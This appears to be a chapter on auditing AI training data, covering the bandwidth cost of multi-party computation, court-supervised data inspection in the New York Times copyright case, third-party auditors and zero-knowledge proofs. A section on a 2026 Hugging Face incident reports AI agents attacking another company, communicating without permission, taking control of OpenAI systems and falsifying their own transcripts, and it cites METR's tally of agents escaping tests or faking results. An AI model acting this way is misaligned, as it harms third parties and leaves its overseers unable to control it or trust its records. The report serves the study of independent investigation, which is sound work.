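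## What multi-party computation costs in bandwidth

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reject maliciously secure MPC because they roughly estimate that using it to train an eight-layer image network would take up to 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) of traffic. They calculate that a cloud company would charge $450,000 to carry it.

The charge is for egress, or data leaving the cloud company's network, and works out at $0.09 a gigabyte. Cloud companies usually lower the rate as volume grows, so the real bill might be smaller. At $0.05 a gigabyte, it would be $250,000. They also tend to charge little or nothing for traffic within a data centre, so the two sides could avoid most of the fee by renting machines in the same one. That would be unwise in an audit, because a company that runs both machines could in principle read both sets of shares and combine them.

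Even with a discount on bandwidth, transferring five petabytes (4 × 10¹⁶ bits) over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 4 million seconds, or about 46 days.

### A measurement of prediction

The source cited for the estimate is a video experiment by Pentyala and colleagues. Their network has eight layers (five convolutional, which scan a picture with small filters, and three fully connected), so it is probably the one behind the estimate. But they trained it without MPC and used MPC only to classify videos with the finished model. For each video, the computing parties classified seven to ten frames, each a 48-by-48-pixel greyscale picture of a face. The table shows the average traffic per party for one video.

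| Computing parties | Semi-honest protocol | Malicious protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 669 GB | 7,783 GB |
| Three, at most one of which cheats | 2.49 GB | 10.98 GB |
| Four, at most one of which cheats | not tested | 4.60 GB |

The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2021. *Private Video Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, a poster by Pentyala, De Cock and Dowsley (2021), cites the conference version and repeats all five figures.

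The network connection is probably part of why two malicious parties needed 2 hours and 20 minutes per video. The parties exchanged data at about 7.4 gigabits a second, over connections that could carry at most 14. On a 1-gigabit line, the traffic for one video would take more than 17 hours.

Since the experiment involved no training under MPC, the 5 petabytes must be an extrapolation. That amount equals the two-party malicious traffic for about 640 videos, or 4,500 to 6,400 frames. Training also requires working backward through the network, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running it forward. If each training picture therefore counts as three predictions, 5 petabytes would cover 1,500 to 2,100 pictures, used once each. Developers normally train image networks on far more pictures, so the estimate looks too low for the two-party malicious setting.

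### The flower classifier at the same rates

Suppose the flower classifier needs as much traffic per picture as the face classifier. The table gives each party's traffic under malicious security.

| Task | Two parties | Three servers |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass over 1,020 pictures | 0.8–1.1 PB | 1.1–1.6 TB |
| One pass of training | 2.4–3.4 PB | 3.4–4.8 TB |
| Fifty passes of training | 119–170 PB | 168–240 TB |
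| Egress fee for fifty passes, at $0.09 a gigabyte | $11–15 million | $15,000–22,000 |

This illustrates only the order of magnitude. The networks differ, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, a common size for image classifiers, contains 65 times as many numbers as one of the face frames, though some newer protocols need less traffic. The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than the amounts because both columns come from the same network on the same machines.

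The first row is close to what the photographer's audit needs, since the audit has to run a feature network on every training picture. At the measured speeds, this would take two parties 10 to 14 days and cost each of them $71,000 to $102,000 in egress fees. With three servers, it would take 1.4 to 2 hours and cost $100 to $145 per server.

The training rows matter if she also wants proof that the committed pictures produced the model. With three servers, fifty passes would take about nine to twelve days, which a provider could tolerate for a small model. But the provider would have to plan for this from the start and deploy the model trained under MPC. Retraining an existing model under MPC would not reproduce its weights, because MPC rounds decimals differently from ordinary training software.

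### The server that must not collude

Going from two parties to three cuts the traffic needed for security against malicious parties by a factor of about 700. Two parties have to produce their Beaver triples through resource-intensive cryptography, while three servers can use much lighter methods if at most one of them cheats.

The saving therefore depends on the third server's operator being honest. The operator could expose either side's files to the other by secretly passing on its shares. It could also work with the provider to falsify the verdict, because the protocol's checks assume that only one party cheats. Two operators can compare files without sending any unusual protocol messages, so the injured side might never find out.

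This still requires less trust than showing someone the files. The operator of the third server sees only random-looking numbers, and a thief who broke into that server alone would learn nothing. But the provider and the photographer have to agree on an outsider whom neither suspects of favouring the other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues object to trusted third parties because such an outsider often does not exist. Their objection also applies to the low-bandwidth versions of MPC, though with less force, since the operator needs no expertise in machine learning and never sees a trade secret.

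Adding a fourth server again cuts the traffic by more than half. The protocol still assumes that at most one server cheats, but the number of pairs that could collude rises from three to six.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning with Packed Secret Sharing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that makes a similar trade-off with larger groups of servers. It uses Shamir secret sharing, which hides a secret as one point on a curve and gives each server a different point on it. If enough servers combine their points, they can reconstruct the curve and recover the secret. Packing puts several secrets on the same curve, so one message between servers replaces several.

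The price is that fewer colluding servers can break the secrecy. If n servers use a curve of degree d, with n at least 2d + 1, and pack k secrets into it, the protocol tolerates this many colluders:

t = d − k + 1

With 21 servers and a curve of degree 10, the protocol by Zhang and colleagues tolerates ten colluders when each curve carries one secret, but only seven when each carries four. In return, it cuts total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 and running time by a factor of up to 1.8, compared with a 2024 protocol for large groups. Both protocols are secure only against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn the secrets, so an auditor could not use either as it stands against a provider that might cheat.

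### A dealer who leaves before the data arrive

Several recent systems keep two computing parties and add an outside dealer. The dealer generates the random Beaver triples in advance, sends each party its shares, and takes no further part. It never holds a share of the pictures or the weights, so its role is smaller than a third server's.

The dealer also must not collude with either side. In the multiplication example in the previous section, the two sides published 4, the difference between the secret x and the random number a. The dealer knows that a is 3, and if it tells the photographer, she can add 3 and 4 to get the provider's secret, 7.

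*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses a dealer for a small audit. Its system, SecureCROWN, checks whether slight changes to a picture could make a classifier score one particular wrong answer above the right one. The provider enters its weights, and the other party enters the picture, the size of the changes, and the two answers to compare. The system computes a lower limit on the right answer's lead over the wrong one under every change of that size. If the limit is above zero, the classifier is safe for that picture and that wrong answer. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the limit can be zero or below even when the classifier is safe.

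The verdicts matched those of the unencrypted check in every test. Once the dealer's material was in place, the checks took between 0.1 and 200 seconds over simulated local and long-distance connections. Bandwidth had little effect on this phase. Raising capacity from 370 to 600 megabits a second, with the same delay, changed the time by less than 2%.

Most of the data moves before the check begins. For a network with five layers of 256 neurons, the dealer first supplies about 5.7 gigabytes, and the check itself then transfers 113 megabytes. Each check uses up the dealer's data, so the next one needs a fresh supply. For the largest network tested, the dealer supplied 31 gigabytes per check.

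Song and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could act as the dealer, or that the two parties could prepare the random numbers themselves. The second option removes the outsider but greatly increases the traffic. They estimate 1.26 terabytes for the five-layer network if the parties are semi-honest, over 200 times as much as with the dealer, and 10.88 terabytes if they may be malicious. The dealer version is secure only against semi-honest parties, so an audit of a possibly dishonest provider would need a stronger protocol.

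### Transformers

The networks so far are tiny by current standards, and none is a Transformer. Transformers are harder for MPC because they use functions with curved graphs, such as GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. MPC can only add, multiply and compare, so it has to approximate the curve with polynomials or look up values in a hidden table.

In *SecDVA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much bandwidth a good approximation uses. Their system lets a buyer learn how much a seller's data would improve the buyer's model, without either side revealing its files. Either party may be malicious, but the dealer, in practice the marketplace where they trade, must be semi-honest and not collude with them.

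In ViT-Tiny, a small Transformer for images, one GeLU layer processes 151,296 numbers per picture. Computing the layer with SecDVA takes 3.6 gigabytes of communication, or about 24 kilobytes per number. Shark, an earlier system that also withstands two malicious parties with the help of a semi-honest dealer, needs 0.7 gigabytes because it approximates GeLU with a much simpler curve. On inputs between −10 and 10, Shark's average error is 2.37, compared with 0.0013 for SecDVA.

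Some loss of accuracy is acceptable when a customer only wants the most likely label, but in an audit it means the parties would be testing a cruder model than the one the provider committed to and customers use. The provider might pass only because of the approximation, or could blame it for a failure.

Wang and colleagues' main SecDVA calculation on one batch of data took 2 hours 23 minutes and transferred 6,674 gigabytes, which would cost about $600 at $0.09 a gigabyte. It covered only the last attention layer of ViT-Tiny, the smallest of the four models they tested without encryption. Instead of training the model, SecDVA uses a linear approximation to estimate how the data would change the weights. The estimate pointed in much the same direction as the one computed without encryption (a cosine similarity of 0.933, where 1 means the same direction).

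The next table sets the two systems side by side.

| Calculation | Who may be malicious | Outsider who must not collude | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness check of one picture, five-layer network (Song and colleagues) | Nobody | Dealer | 5.8 GB |
| Same check, no dealer | Nobody | None | 1.26 TB |
| Same check, no dealer | Either party | None | 10.88 TB |
| Effect of one batch on one layer of ViT-Tiny (Wang and colleagues) | Either party | Semi-honest dealer | 6.67 TB |

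Full training with MPC is much further from being practical. Wang and colleagues judge that secure training protocols do not scale to modern Transformers, and that general-purpose MPC with malicious security is too inefficient even for running one. They cite a leading semi-honest protocol that takes over 3.5 hours to train a four-layer network. Most MPC systems for Transformer predictions also assume semi-honest parties, so their speeds are a poor guide to how fast an audit would run. The BERT training time that Lycklama and colleagues report has the same limitation.

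### Audits that are affordable now

Checking that a party has entered the data it committed to now takes almost no time. For a 32-megabyte dataset, an earlier system that recomputed a standard hash under MPC took 119 seconds. Wang and colleagues do the check in about 2 milliseconds, using a commitment designed for the purpose and a zero-knowledge proof.

Comparing features is cheap as well. A million of the sign tests in SecDVA take 2,178 megabytes, so the photographer's 51,000 comparisons would need about 111. The parties also have to compute the distances, which they can do mostly as one large multiplication:

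‖x − r‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(x · r)

Here x stands for the features of a training picture and r for those of one of her pictures. With 500 features per picture, this step would send less than 20 megabytes, based on the message sizes that Song and colleagues give for semi-honest parties. The dealer's material and protection against malicious parties would add to that, but the total should stay small enough for an ordinary internet connection.

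Running the feature network under MPC therefore accounts for nearly all the resources her audit uses. If each side extracted its own features beforehand, the comparison would take minutes at most, but the provider would also have to prove that its features came from the committed pictures.

Tests of a small finished model are affordable with three servers. At the rates that Pentyala and colleagues measured, the 10,000-item accuracy test described earlier would take 13 to 19 hours, and each server would transfer 11 to 16 terabytes, at a cost of about $1,000 to $1,400 in egress fees. Two parties with no outside help would each have to transfer 8 to 11 petabytes, which is impractical in almost any dispute.

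Repeating a language model's pretraining under MPC would take an impractical amount of bandwidth. OPEN-1B, the small model that Donaghy and colleagues built for replay, trained on 400 billion tokens. ViT-Tiny represents a picture as 197 tokens, so the GeLU layer in SecDVA generates about 18 megabytes of traffic per token. For 400 billion tokens, one such layer would generate about 7,400 petabytes on the forward pass alone. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 186 years to carry that much data.

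## Letting a trusted third party see the model and data

An auditor with access to the provider's files needs almost no bandwidth. On an ordinary computer, she can compare the photographer's 50 pictures with the provider's 1,020 in minutes and report whether any match, without revealing anything else. Cryptographers judge their protocols against an ideal third party who is perfectly trustworthy, but a real auditor can take a bribe, lose a laptop or make a mistake.

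An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. The provider, the photographer or some authority picks the auditor, and someone agrees to pay her.
2. The two sides settle what she will check and which files, machines and people she may use.
3. The provider commits to its data and weights, and the auditor confirms that the files in front of her match the commitments.
4. She runs the audit function and follows up anything that looks odd.
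5. She writes a report. The provider may have a right to cut secrets from it before anyone else reads it.
6. If she leaks a secret or gets the answer wrong, somebody bears the loss.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to hire the auditor, since it already has the files and the money. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a provider can talk to several firms and hire the most lenient one. If the photographer hires the auditor, the incentives favor strictness instead.

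The two sides could instead take turns striking names from a list, or each nominate someone and let the nominees choose a third person. A court can also choose for them. In civil cases, US federal courts may appoint their own expert and divide the fee between the parties.

An undisclosed payment can discredit a report even if the work is sound. According to OpenAI's own chronology of its copyright case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers' side cited a study that the publishers' lawyers had funded without disclosing it. OpenAI filed a motion about this in September 2026. The court granted the motion in October, and the publishers withdrew the study.

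### What the auditor may see

| Access | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | How the model behaves on her tests | What the provider trained it on |
| The weights | How well the model performs, and whether customers get this one | What the provider trained it on |
| The training data | Whether the folder contains the photographer's pictures | Whether the folder is complete and produced this model |
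| Data, weights and training record | Whether the folder produced the model, if she can replay the run | What went into any earlier model that the provider built on |
| Staff, invoices and download logs | Whether the provider collected pictures that it did not declare | Whatever staff conceal or the provider has deleted |

The last row has no counterpart in replay or MPC, which both start from the files that the provider submits. An auditor with the download log can instead start from a record that the provider made for another purpose. Suppose the log lists 1,020 pictures and the provider has since replaced the photographer's 12 with pictures of tulips. If the auditor looks up 100 log entries at random, she has about a 71% chance of finding at least one picture that is no longer in the folder. With a log this short, she can check every entry. A provider that expects an audit might edit the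 log too, but invoices, backups or the employee who did the downloading could still reveal the change.

### Where she works, and who pays for a leak

An auditor working on her own machines can use whatever software she likes, and nobody sees what she searches for. The provider will usually prefer that she work in a sealed room on its premises, where she cannot copy the files.

A dishonest provider could load a cleaned copy of the folder, because it supplies the computer in the sealed room. Checking the folder's hash against the published commitment helps only if the auditor can trust the machine that computes the hash, since a rigged laptop could display the right hash for the wrong folder. She could bring her own computer and leave it in the room permanently, or run the check on a machine that both sides have inspected.

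A contract can make an auditor liable for a leak, but the auditor may not be able to cover the loss. If the leaked data was worth $50 million and the auditor runs a three-person firm with $1 million in assets, she can pay at most $1 million plus whatever her insurer will cover. A large accounting firm could pay more, but it is also more likely to have the provider, or one of the provider's competitors, as a client.

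The contract also tends to protect the provider rather than the rightsholders. If only the provider signs it with the auditor, the auditor owes the provider damages for a leak, while the photographer may struggle to sue the auditor for wrongly passing the model. The auditor then has a stronger reason to guard the secrets than to find the copies. The provider could correct this by giving rightsholders the right to enforce the contract.

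### Inspection under a court order

Copyright suits have already given outsiders access to secret training data. Futurism describes an agreement that let representatives of several authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, examine OpenAI's data on a locked-down computer at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI had never before allowed an outside party to see the data.

The inspectors in these cases are lawyers and experts who work for the accuser. The court admits them and restricts what they can carry out of the room, rather than looking for someone whom both sides trust.

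The most detailed terms come from *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is also a defendant. They cover the data that Microsoft used for post-training, the further training that a model gets after its main run. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025):

- Microsoft chooses the secure location and supplies an isolated laptop.
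- Inspectors sign a non-disclosure agreement, give their names at least five business days before their first visit, show photo identification and sign a log every day.
- They may not bring phones, cameras or drives. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to see that nobody copies anything.
- They may ask for their own software, normally seven days ahead, and Microsoft may not refuse without good reason.
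- Their notes may record hits, file sizes and match scores but may not reproduce any training data.
- If they need an extract for a court filing, Microsoft has seven business days to hand it over or object. If the two sides cannot agree, the court decides.

The rule about notes comes close to the ideal of revealing only the audit function's result. An expert acting for the photographer could leave with a note reading "12 matches, closest distance 0.14" and no pictures.

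The notes are labeled "attorneys' eyes only". In a parallel group of cases brought by authors, the *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) reserves this label for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure to another party would create a substantial risk of serious harm. The photographer's lawyer might therefore know what the folder held but be unable to tell her. Anthropic and a group of authors proposed a similar room in a *Joint Stipulation* (2025), with no internet connection and a directory describing how the company had organized its data.

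### Two years of inspecting OpenAI's data

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. In February 2024 it asked OpenAI for documents on the use of its articles in training and for a complete list of the items in the training data. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. The court ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco with laptops supplied by OpenAI.

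The Times and its fellow publishers describe what followed in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Neither of the two main law firms had an office in San Francisco, so lawyers and experts flew across the country. The publishers report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, along with searches that OpenAI shut down midway and software that it refused to install. *OpenAI Accidentally Deletes Data in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased programs and search results from one of the machines.

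OpenAI disputes the last point. It says that the Times asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive where the inspectors should not have been storing their work. It also says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again. Both sides agree that inspectors lost work on a machine that OpenAI controlled, and neither suggests that the training data itself changed.

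The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They received results nine months after OpenAI told the court it could not search efficiently.

Their most serious allegation is that OpenAI had searched for their articles before and hid this for two years. They say it emerged only in April 2026, when the court made an OpenAI employee testify a second time because he had come unprepared to the first session. The public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, so readers cannot judge it for themselves. OpenAI denies the allegation, arguing that it neither misrepresented its ability to search nor violated an order to preserve evidence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Whoever is right, the dispute concerns what software OpenAI had on its own systems. Finding that out required questioning under oath, because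 nobody could have learned it from a laptop in the sandbox.

The same case shows how a sample can go wrong. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations to find out how often ChatGPT repeats their articles, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the conversations that touched on the publishers' works, but a judge ordered it to produce the whole sample. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) lists the safeguards the judge thought sufficient to protect users' privacy: the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the existing secrecy order.

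According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the sampled conversations because it had kept deleting them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They write that OpenAI then redacted so much of the sample that the court called it "unusable". If the missing conversations differed from the rest, the substitutes bias the result. If OpenAI had published a Merkle root of its logs when the parties drew the sample, the inspectors could have detected every substitution, though they could not have used the hash to recover the deleted conversations.

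As of 2 November 2026, nearly three years after the New York Times sued OpenAI, publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Three investigators at OpenAI

A developer can also invite outsiders to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, did the work. They published their findings and the terms of their access on 26 August in *Brief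 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate.

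The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They saw about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts for their first two visits, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search.

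They then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Like the check with the download log, this one uses one record to look for gaps in another. It works only if whoever removed something from the first record left the second alone, and OpenAI had supplied both.

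Some things they could not check:

- **The main model.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that drove most of the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They could read what it had done but could not run it to see what it would do in other situations.
- **The integrity of the records.** OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to the contrary. The agents themselves had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message record on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter it. The investigators thought that significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.
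- **Events before and after.** OpenAI had already disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission in training since May and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July. Neither fell within the agreed scope.
- **OpenAI's own report.** They did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task.

OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public from what the investigators published, except their description of the terms of their engagement. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, which paraphrases others.

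As protection, METR opened its report with a statement that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because an auditor can warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is. Readers can rely on the warning only as far as they trust the auditor's judgement of what is important.

An auditor who takes no fee may still need the company's permission for future audits. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

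### Four objections from 2024

These cases support some of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' objections to third parties: trade secrets, price, scarce expertise and the lack of anyone acceptable to both sides.

Courts have not accepted providers' wish to protect trade secrets as a reason to deny outsiders access. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a suit in which OpenAI had to hand over an entire training dataset. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record and told the parties to draw up a new security plan. OpenAI's chronology contains many complaints about the Times but none about training data leaking from the inspection room, which is modest evidence that inspection rooms keep data secure. However, an expert may remember which sources a provider thought worth paying for, and if she later advises a competitor, a breach of her non-disclosure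 agreement would be hard to prove.

The price depends far more on how hostile the two sides are than on the computation. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that the New York Times has spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court. That sum covers whole lawsuits, not just inspection, but the publishers count fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences in the dispute over evidence alone. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that discovery has taken "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars". The METR investigation, with a cooperative provider, took three people six days on site, plus the writing and the $400,000 of computing. In the flower case, the audit could take a day with a willing provider but 150 hours with an unwilling one. At an assumed $500 an hour,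 those 150 hours come to $75,000, more than most photographers could expect for licensing 12 pictures.

The objection that expertise is scarce has held up best, at least for difficult questions. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 74 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. An auditor who needs the provider's tools to understand its records is not fully independent of it, even if both are honest. For easier questions, such as whether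 a folder contains near-copies of 50 pictures, any competent programmer could do the search.

Litigation does not require an expert whom both sides accept. Courts give access to experts whom the provider distrusts, monitor them, and let the provider's lawyers question them before a judge. Outside court, nobody can force the provider to give access to the model and data, so finding someone acceptable to both sides remains a problem.

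### Who appoints the auditor under current and proposed rules

A court order serves the parties to one lawsuit, but standing rules could let more people benefit from an audit if the rules specify who appoints the auditor and what she is entitled to see.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the Act when the provider's documents do not show this, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but an individual, such as a photographer, cannot order one. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The article does not explicitly mention training data, though the Commission can request further information under a separate power. A provider that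 refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The original timetable allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2026.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. As first drafted, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Each developer would choose its own certifier, so certifiers would have an incentive to compete on leniency unless the attorney general was ready to revoke their designation. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct by them. A register makes it easier to find auditors and remove bad ones, but it does not entitle auditors to see anyone's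 files.

In the United States, the largest AI companies have so far only made promises about auditing. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and an external auditor. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could therefore withhold a file from the auditor without breaking the law, whoever appointed the auditor.

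The news agency ANI reported that earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Evaluators who stay for months could notice things that three visitors would miss in six days. But even after such a pledge, a company can choose the evaluators, set their access and end the arrangement, unless it signs a contract that says otherwise.

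The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. For the worst ones, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data, which is more than any of the arrangements above guarantees.

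### What people can judge

Every other method needs an audit function that a computer can evaluate, and some questions can't be written as one. METR's seven questions included how the agents reasoned and whether the test's design contributed to their misconduct, which no formula can answer. In the flower case, the function can find a near-copy of the photographer's tulip, but someone has to read the licence to decide whether the provider had paid for the photo.

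Human auditors can also change course. METR's investigators saw that their first set of transcripts had gaps and asked for a better one. An auditor who finds an empty directory called "scraped_originals" can ask who emptied it and when, whereas a protocol only compares the images it was given. This gives the auditor some chance of finding undeclared data, which most technical checks miss.

A trusted third party can also audit old models, including those whose provider kept no training record. A cryptographic protocol cannot force a provider to take part, but a court or regulator can order it to make available the employees, contracts and hard drives it still has.

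*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes extending legal compulsion through a national data trust, a public body whose trustees would manage training data for the public. The trust would collect text and pictures from the internet, license them to AI developers for a share of their revenue, and check that participating developers used no other training data. Trustees would report regularly to the legislature, and the royalties would go into funds for people such as artists whose work the models draw on.

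Unlike most auditors, such a trust would hold the training data before the provider did. The photographer could ask the trust whether her pictures were in a collection without exposing the provider's secret data, because there would be none. The problem of completeness would remain, since the trust would still have to show that a developer had not added a private folder of its own. The trust would also have a financial interest in the companies it supervised, because the money for artists would depend on the developers' sales. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that setting up the trust would take substantial political will and that developers may rely less on human-made data as they train on text and pictures generated by other models.

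### Doubted if chosen, feared if imposed

OpenAI invited METR, set the dates, supplied the records and could edit the report. The investigators describe the company as forthcoming, and they published unflattering findings about it. A reader who distrusts OpenAI can still suspect that the worst happened outside the agreed dates, and the report cannot prove otherwise. A longer report from the same investigators would not help much, because such a reader doubts the arrangement itself.

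The publishers' experts had the opposite problem. Nobody could suspect them of favouring OpenAI, so the company had reason to fear what they might learn and disclose. To prevent leaks, they had to work in one room, on supervised machines, with software that needed approval. These precautions also gave OpenAI the means to obstruct the search, which the publishers accuse it of doing. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a provider is honestly protecting its secrets or dishonestly stalling.

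An auditor's report is more believable if she can set her own scope, work on her own machines and publish without edits, but these freedoms also make a leak more damaging. Removing them reassures the provider but gives the public less reason to believe her. If both sides accepted an auditor, the photographer could have an answer within a day, but each side is likely to judge any candidate by who proposed her.

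## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware as substitutes for trust

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider and the photographer don't have to agree on an auditor. The provider runs the audit function on its own machines, so the data and weights stay there. It then publishes the result with a short proof file that anyone can check. If the provider ran a different function or used data other than what it committed to, it could not feasibly produce a file that passes.

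Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, list the properties such a proof must have:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince an honest checker of a true statement.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince an honest checker of a false one.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

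In most practical systems, soundness holds only against cheats with limited computing power, which in practice means everyone.

Replayed training shows the auditor the data and weights. MPC hides them, but ordinary versions convince only the participants, and a trusted third party's report convinces only those who trust that party. The photographer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof to a court, which could check it months later without the provider's help. Unlike with MPC, however, the provider would see her 50 pictures, because it computes the audit function.

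### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and an auditor can check a long sum by testing it at a few random points. Suppose the provider has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 1, and claims that they add up to 9. Both sides treat the numbers as the corners of a square, described by this formula:

T(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y) + xy

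When x and y are 0 or 1, the formula gives one of the four numbers, but it also has a value everywhere else. Only the provider knows the formula. The check then runs as follows:

1. The provider adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, 4 + x. The auditor works out its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 5, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 10, which gives 14.
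3. The provider puts x = 10 into the formula and sends what remains, 13 − 12y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 13 and 1, which add up to 14 as they should.
4. She picks a random value for y, say 5, which gives −47. The provider opens its commitment at the single point (10, 5) to prove that the formula really gives −47 there.

A provider that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 4 + 2x, which equals the true one only at x = 0. For any other x, the provider has to support a false value in the next step, and the opening at the end exposes the false claim. Real protocols draw x and y from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so a lucky pick is not a practical concern.

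This procedure, called sumcheck, dates from 1992. Liang and colleagues use it to check tables of more than eight million numbers in 23 rounds. They also add random masks to the provider's messages, because the unmasked messages would reveal partial sums.

Some operations, such as ReLU, are not sums. The provider can show that each ReLU input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs, such as (−3, 0) and (2, 2), without revealing which pair it is.

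The auditor doesn't have to be present to pick the random numbers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using zero-knowledge proofs in regulatory audits, describes the standard remedy, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The provider derives each random number from a hash of the messages so far, so it cannot choose a convenient one, and the whole exchange can be stored in a file.

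### ZkAudit, step by step

ZkAudit, the protocol by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, applies proofs of this general kind to both the training and the audit. It uses a proof system called halo2, which also turns the calculation into polynomials and tests them, although the details differ from sumcheck. For the flower classifier, the procedure would be:

1. The provider commits to each of the 1,020 photographs, sorts the commitments so that their order carries no choice of its own, and posts them publicly.
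2. A public source of random numbers, which the provider does not control, fixes the order in which training uses the photographs.
3. The provider trains the model and produces proofs for every gradient step. They cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weights.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The photographer sends her audit function. The provider runs it on the committed photographs and weights, then publishes the result with another proof. This proof includes a hash of the weights, which must match the commitment from step 4.

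A provider that replaced her 12 pictures with pictures of tulips, or left them off the list, could not complete step 3, for the same reason it would fail a full replay. It could honestly train a second model on the tulips and prove that it had done so, but the proof would apply only to the second model.

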